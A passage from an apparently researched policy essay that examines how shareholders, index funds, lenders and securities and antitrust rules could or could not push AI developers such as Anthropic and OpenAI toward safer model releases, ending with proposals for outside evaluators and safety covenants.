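- The terms of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, and any related correspondence with OpenAI, would show whether Nvidia sought compensation or safer tests.
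- Anthropic's correspondence with Amazon and Google would show what they wanted it to do about the defence department's demands.
- Unredacted partnership contracts would show which investors had a right to object before a release. Records of meetings would show whether they used it.

The minutes would be the most valuable, because they should cover ordinary decisions as well as crises. Suppose Microsoft's representatives had asked for more testing in eight of 20 recorded reviews and an earlier release in two. That would be good evidence that giving an investor a formal role in safety can work. If the numbers were reversed, lawmakers would have a strong reason to keep investors out of release decisions and only require them to report what they know. A regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain the minutes without waiting for another lawsuit.

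## Where shareholder engagement works poorly for AI developers

Microsoft was able to put pressure on OpenAI in November 2023 because it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff and withdraw computing power. A pension fund can do neither, but it can meet the managers, write letters, vote and complain in public. Supporters of stewardship hope this will be enough. Investors have used these methods on other companies for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

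### What engagement has achieved elsewhere

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examines one large investor's attempts to change environmental, social and governance practices at 613 listed US companies between 1999 and 2009. Of the 2,152 attempts, 18% succeeded, meaning that the company made the requested change. The success rate was 24% on governance but only 13% on environmental and social matters, which also took more contacts with the company. A success took nearly a year and a half on average, and the median was one year.

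When a company agreed to a change, its shares did about 7% better over the following year than those of companies of similar size, while the share prices of companies that refused changed little. The investor seems to have asked for changes that made companies more valuable, although companies that were already improving may have found it easier to agree. Companies were more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation and could afford the change.

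The best-known campaign took place at ExxonMobil in 2021. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with 0.02% of the shares, nominated four directors because it thought the oil company was badly prepared for the shift away from fossil fuels. Argus Media reported that the fund won three of the 12 board seats after five months. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) gives the margin for the last of those seats as 72.7 million votes, or 1.7% of the shares.

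Engine No. 1 won by persuading much larger shareholders. BlackRock held 6.7% of ExxonMobil and supported three of Engine No. 1's four board candidates, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021). Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) adds that Vanguard and State Street each supported at least two. The effect on ExxonMobil's business was less impressive. The company later set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but in 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

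Climate Action 100+, a coalition of more than 600 investors, has pressed 168 high-emitting companies to act on climate change, according to LSE. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) tested whether the coalition caused those companies to change. It found an effect only on the targets companies set for cutting emissions, and only among companies that investors had chosen at their own discretion. Investors may have chosen companies they expected to be receptive. It also made little difference whether the coalition's members owned 10% or 20% of a company, as IPE notes.

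A company's targets can be a poor guide to what it does next. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found little evidence that companies made large or immediate emission cuts after adopting net zero targets. Similarly, an AI developer could publish an excellent safety policy under pressure from shareholders and still release its next model on the date it had already planned.

Investors in AI developers have few of the advantages that shareholders usually had where engagement worked. Those shareholders could remove directors, and they had data to compare companies. The harm developed over years, so an 18-month campaign was not too late. The change they wanted was also often good for the share price.

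### Votes that can't replace the board

A campaign like Engine No. 1's would fail at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders choose the directors between them. Because the founders own Class A shares as well as their special share, outside shareholders together could probably cast fewer than 40% of the general votes.

Shareholders also can't count on an independent committee to nominate a candidate. KSL reports that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement to have a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

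If the founders deadlock, their special share generally follows the split among Class A holders, so outside shareholders could decide the vote. This could happen if three founders supported a safety proposal, three opposed it and one abstained. But someone who can persuade three founders probably only needs to persuade one more, so lobbying the founders makes more sense than campaigning among shareholders.

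Class A holders have some legal protection, because Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would damage its rights. Holding the Trust to its purpose is much harder. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) finds that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the listing price, that would probably take more than $40 billion worth of shares.

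The usual remedy is to put a safety expert on the board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee currently consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research. A director with that background could read confidential test results and notice when an assessment was weak.

The Trust could appoint such a person without asking shareholders, and investors could reasonably urge it to do so. This would help, though the other directors could outvote that person. It would work less well if investors chose the director. A director owes duties to the company and usually can't pass confidential results to the fund that nominated them. At OpenAI, an investors' nominee would also undermine the safety conditions that state officials negotiated.

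### Selling shares that index funds have to buy

An unhappy shareholder can usually sell, but an index fund can't while the company remains in its index. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), and investment products with more than $800 billion in assets follow that index. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by the bank Berenberg that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month. If a pension fund sold $500 million of shares in protest that month, index funds could be buying more than 38 times as much, regardless of why the pension fund sold.

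Anthropic doesn't lose money when a shareholder sells, because the buyer pays the seller. A lower share price could make it more expensive to raise money later or to pay employees in shares. But Anthropic has little need to raise money soon. Its listing raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares sold under the banks' option, and the private placement raised another $26 billion.

A sale by Nvidia might be different. Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) reports that buyers in the private placement can sell their shares at any time. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these shares a few weeks after buying them, other investors would wonder what it knew.

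Refusing a company money it still needs is more effective than shareholder engagement. OpenAI is private and has large bills to pay, and Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reports that Altman has put off a listing until at least 2027. Investors in its next funding round could insist on safety conditions before they invest. This would work only if OpenAI couldn't easily replace them, and the demand for Anthropic's shares suggests it could.

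Index providers could also refuse to add a company until it met certain conditions. S&P kept new companies with several classes of shares out of the S&P 500 between 2017 and 2023. But in 2026 FTSE Russell and Nasdaq started adding very large companies sooner. Excluding Anthropic would have removed buyers for roughly 29% of the shares it first planned to sell. That might have lowered the price, but Anthropic had orders for several times as many shares as it was offering, so exclusion probably wouldn't have changed how it tested its models.

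### Evidence that is hard to compare and awkward to receive

Investors can compare two electricity companies by how much carbon dioxide each emits per unit of power. Hastreiter used such measures to check whether companies had really improved. There is no similar measure of how likely an AI model is to escape human control. One developer's model might fail 3% of its safety tests and another's 1% simply because the first developer set harder tests.

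According to Anthropic, its Frontier Red Team studies before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers. Sharma says that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the same danger anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve. An investor can judge whether this procedure is sensible, but it would need to see the assessment results to judge a particular decision.

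Seeing unpublished test results could cause an investor legal trouble. Suppose Anthropic told a fund privately that its next model had failed a test and would be three months late. The news would probably affect the share price, so the fund might break insider trading law if it traded before the news was public. US rules also require a listed company that shares such information with an investor either to publish it or to get a promise of confidentiality. An index fund buys and sells almost every day as savers add and withdraw money, so it can't stop trading for three months. It could confine the information to a separate team, but a leak would be serious, and most funds don't have staff who can interpret the tests.

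Outside evaluators could solve much of this problem. They would examine the models under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the same basic facts about every developer, such as which tests they ran, whether they had full access and whether the developer fixed serious failures before release. If all investors received the report at the same time, none would have to stop trading. The evaluators could leave out details that would help an attacker.

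Outside evaluation is one of the better remedies because it gives investors comparable evidence without asking them to become AI experts. Its main weakness is that a developer might choose and pay an evaluator known to be lenient. Rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling. A regulator or an independent fund could assign the evaluators instead. Shareholders also can't force Anthropic to give evaluators access, so evaluation there would require the company's agreement, a contract or a law.

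### Decisions that won't wait for a meeting

Shareholders often have to wait months for a chance to vote, but a developer may make an important safety decision in a few days.

| Event | Time it takes or took |
|---|---|
| One annual meeting to the next | About a year |
| A successful engagement in the study by Dimson, Karakaş and Li | One year at the median, nearly 18 months on average |
| Engine No. 1's campaign | Five months |
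| OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 to its second | About a month |
| Altman's dismissal to his return | Four days |

New shareholders have to wait even longer to file a proposal. Under current rules, an investor must first hold $25,000 worth of shares for a year, or $2,000 worth for three years. An investor who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing will probably have to wait until the 2028 annual meeting for a vote on its own proposal.

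An AI developer may change a great deal while an investor is negotiating with it. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose from $787 million in 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in 2026. An investor that spent that year negotiating a safety policy could have ended up with one written for a much smaller business.

Investors can partly avoid the timing problem by pressing for rules that apply to every future release. These rules don't change every week, so shareholders have time to discuss them. Sharma proposes that boards decide in advance who can pause a launch, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes, and who can override the pause. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release.

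Sharma also wants companies to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. For Anthropic, the cost would be roughly $20 billion if it had to pay its $800 billion of compute commitments evenly over ten years. It has just raised $119.5 billion, and its existing models would still bring in money during the delay, so investors could fairly ask why it couldn't afford one. Its ability to afford a delay may change, since it took on $517 billion of those commitments in 11 months, according to a report that Randall cites.

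Rules agreed in advance are probably the best way to fix the timing problem, as long as managers face consequences for ignoring them. Sharma suggests that a board committee should hear about any breach promptly. Shareholders would usually find out much later, perhaps after an accident.

### Losses the share price leaves out

Even a well-informed shareholder may have no financial reason to ask for a delay. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion. Releasing a new model would add $40 billion to its value if all went well, but there is a 1% chance that the model would cause $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. Because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, the company's value after the release is:

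99% × $1,540 billion + 1% × $0 = about $1,525 billion

The release would raise the share price by about 1.6%. If shareholders had to pay for all the damage, it would reduce the company's value by 4%, to $1,440 billion. Shareholders can't lose more once their shares are worthless, so the price would still rise by 1.6% if the accident caused $100 trillion of damage.

The investor in the study by Dimson, Karakaş and Li could point to higher share prices when its requests succeeded. An investor who persuaded this developer to cancel the release would cost the developer's shareholders $25 billion. A universal owner might still want the cancellation because of the damage to other companies in its portfolio, but the developer's managers would not share that reason.

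The market's reaction to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown fits this example. AI-related shares fell the following Monday because investors worried about the effect on companies across the industry. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the analyst Gil Luria told CNBC that investors might not mind such calls, since the companies weren't really stopping. But at least that day, investors seem to have worried more about slower growth than about accidents.

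Shareholder engagement can't fix the weak incentive to prevent accidents that cause more damage than the company can pay for. A board could cancel executives' bonuses after a serious incident, which would make executives more careful about small accidents. It would add little protection against an accident big enough to bankrupt the company, because that accident would already make their shares worthless. Making owners pay for the damage the company can't cover would strengthen that incentive directly, but only a legislature could do that.

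The share price does reflect smaller harms. A developer would have to pay a $20 billion settlement over fraud or children's safety from its own funds, so shareholders have good reason to press it about these risks.

### New limits on pressing management

US securities rules have made it riskier for the largest investors to press companies hard, because a holder of more than 5% can lose the right to file the short Schedule 13G by trying to influence control of a company. White & Case's *Under pressure* (2025) explains that before 2025, investors relied on SEC staff guidance about which topics they could raise. In February 2025, SEC staff shifted the focus to how investors raise those topics.

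An investor that files the short-form Schedule 13G can tell managers its views and how they might affect its votes. It may lose the right to use that form if it makes its support for a director depend on a change of policy. BlackRock, for example, could tell a developer that outside evaluators should test every major model. If it added that it would otherwise vote against the chair, it might have to file the longer Schedule 13D.

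Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that large institutions would become more careful and that companies would feel less pressure from them. Cooley (2025) describes the response as swift and widespread. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the new guidance.

The staff softened the position a little in September 2026. An investor doesn't lose the short form just by accepting a company's invitation to discuss its votes, asking what a disclosure means, or talking to someone campaigning for votes. BlackRock could therefore still talk to a fund like Engine No. 1 and vote for its candidates, but it couldn't safely press ExxonMobil's managers to accept them.

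The guidance doesn't affect small investors, who can threaten to vote against any director. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would probably cost more than $20 billion, so few outside funds will reach 5% soon. The guidance matters more at Amazon and Microsoft, where BlackRock and Vanguard have long held more than 5%. Those managers could publish a general policy of opposing directors at any AI company that doesn't allow outside testing. Companies could read the policy, so the managers wouldn't have to make private threats. This should work fairly well, though the staff judge each case on its facts.

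Filing a proposal has also become harder. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a qualifying shareholder put a proposal in the company's own voting papers, at the company's expense. For decades, SEC staff gave companies their view on whether a proposal could be left out. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that had made it harder to exclude proposals on broad social issues. That November they stopped assessing most exclusions for the 2026 season, and in August 2026 they stopped responding to requests for their view, according to Mondaq's *From No-Action To No Response* (2026). A company must still file its reasons for leaving a proposal out at least 80 days before it files its final voting papers.

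On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the agency never had the authority to make the rule and that state law should govern shareholder proposals. Shareholders would generally have to prepare and distribute their own voting papers, unless state law or the company's own rules gave them another route. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) adds that even then, the company could often vote against the proposal on behalf of shareholders who had entrusted their votes to it. Each shareholder could prevent this for their own votes by ticking a box.

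The change would make little difference at Anthropic, because the founders could defeat a proposal anyway. Shareholders of companies without a controlling founder would lose more. National Law Review's *SEC Staff Updates Policies on Shareholder Proposals* (2026) predicts that some will turn to "zero-slate" campaigns, in which an investor asks other shareholders to support a proposal but doesn't nominate directors. Large funds could afford this, but a small charity with $25,000 of shares probably couldn't. Companies could also promise to keep including proposals, but those that most need outside pressure are the least likely to do so.

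### Acting together in rival companies

Investors would have more influence if they acted together, but competition law limits what they can jointly ask for. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a joint request to delay several companies' AI models could look like such an agreement.

Texas and ten other states made a similar claim about coal in November 2024. They sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce production. The asset managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed without deciding whether the claims were true.

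Funds that jointly demanded that Alphabet, Anthropic and Microsoft all delay their next models by six months would run a similar antitrust risk. Each fund would be safer deciding for itself and asking each company for outside testing, without discussing launch dates or passing on what a rival had said. This approach keeps the less controversial part of engagement but gives up the coordinated slowdown that some investors may want most. The US Justice Department can tell applicants whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't bind state officials or private parties. Only a law exempting specific safety agreements would give investors much certainty.

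### Safety covenants

A covenant is a promise in a contract, usually with a stated consequence for breaking it. Lenders often use covenants to stop borrowers from taking on too much debt. A safety covenant could make an investor's next payment to an AI developer depend on whether outside evaluators had full access to the developer's latest model before release. Amazon and Anthropic, for example, could add this condition to the instalments Amazon has promised.

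If a developer lost further funding for failing a test, it would have a reason to choose easier tests. It would be better to withhold funding only if the developer refused to test, hid a result or released the model before the evaluators had finished. The penalty also shouldn't bankrupt the company, so withholding new funding is safer than demanding repayment. A compute contract could similarly let the cloud provider withhold extra training chips until the evaluators had access.

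A covenant avoids several of the problems with shareholder votes. The investor doesn't need a majority, the consequence can follow within days, and only the evaluators have to see the confidential results. SEC staff guidance from November 2026 makes a covenant easier to negotiate. Investors who jointly negotiate the terms of a share sale don't have to report their stakes as a single group just because they negotiated together, as long as each decides for itself whether to invest and they don't agree to act together afterwards. The guidance doesn't protect them from competition law.

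Covenants would work best at a developer that needs money, such as OpenAI. Anthropic could turn down an investor whose terms it disliked. An investor might also waive a covenant to allow a profitable launch, so another body should be able to enforce it. That body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI. With that change, a covenant would probably do more than any shareholder vote at either company.

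### Where engagement still fits

Engagement makes more sense at the listed companies that finance and supply the developers. At Amazon and Microsoft, each ordinary share has one vote and no founder controls the result, so outside shareholders could replace directors as they did at ExxonMobil. Since 2022, US rules have let shareholders in contested elections choose candidates from both sides on one voting card, which makes it easier to elect a single director with AI expertise. Alphabet is a harder target because its founders hold extra votes.

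The practices investors might want these companies to change are also easier to deal with than a particular release. Supply contracts last for years, and an outsider can check whether a company publishes its rights over a developer or has a policy on suspending dangerous work. Amazon and Microsoft also have reputations with millions of customers to protect. In the study by Dimson, Karakaş and Li, companies with such reputations were more likely to agree to investors' requests.

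A pension fund could ask Amazon to let Anthropic postpone its payments for three months whenever it delays a model for safety reasons. Anthropic has promised to spend about $11 billion a year with Amazon, or $2.75 billion a quarter. At an interest rate of 5%, receiving one quarter's payment three months late would cost Amazon about $34 million. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth roughly $140 billion, so the change would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing that stake by about one in 4,000.

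A trustee could make that request for purely financial reasons. Amazon's managers might worry that Anthropic would call an ordinary delay a safety pause to get more time to pay. They could ask an outside evaluator to confirm the reason for the delay. Anthropic would have little reason to object to a clause that lets it pay later.
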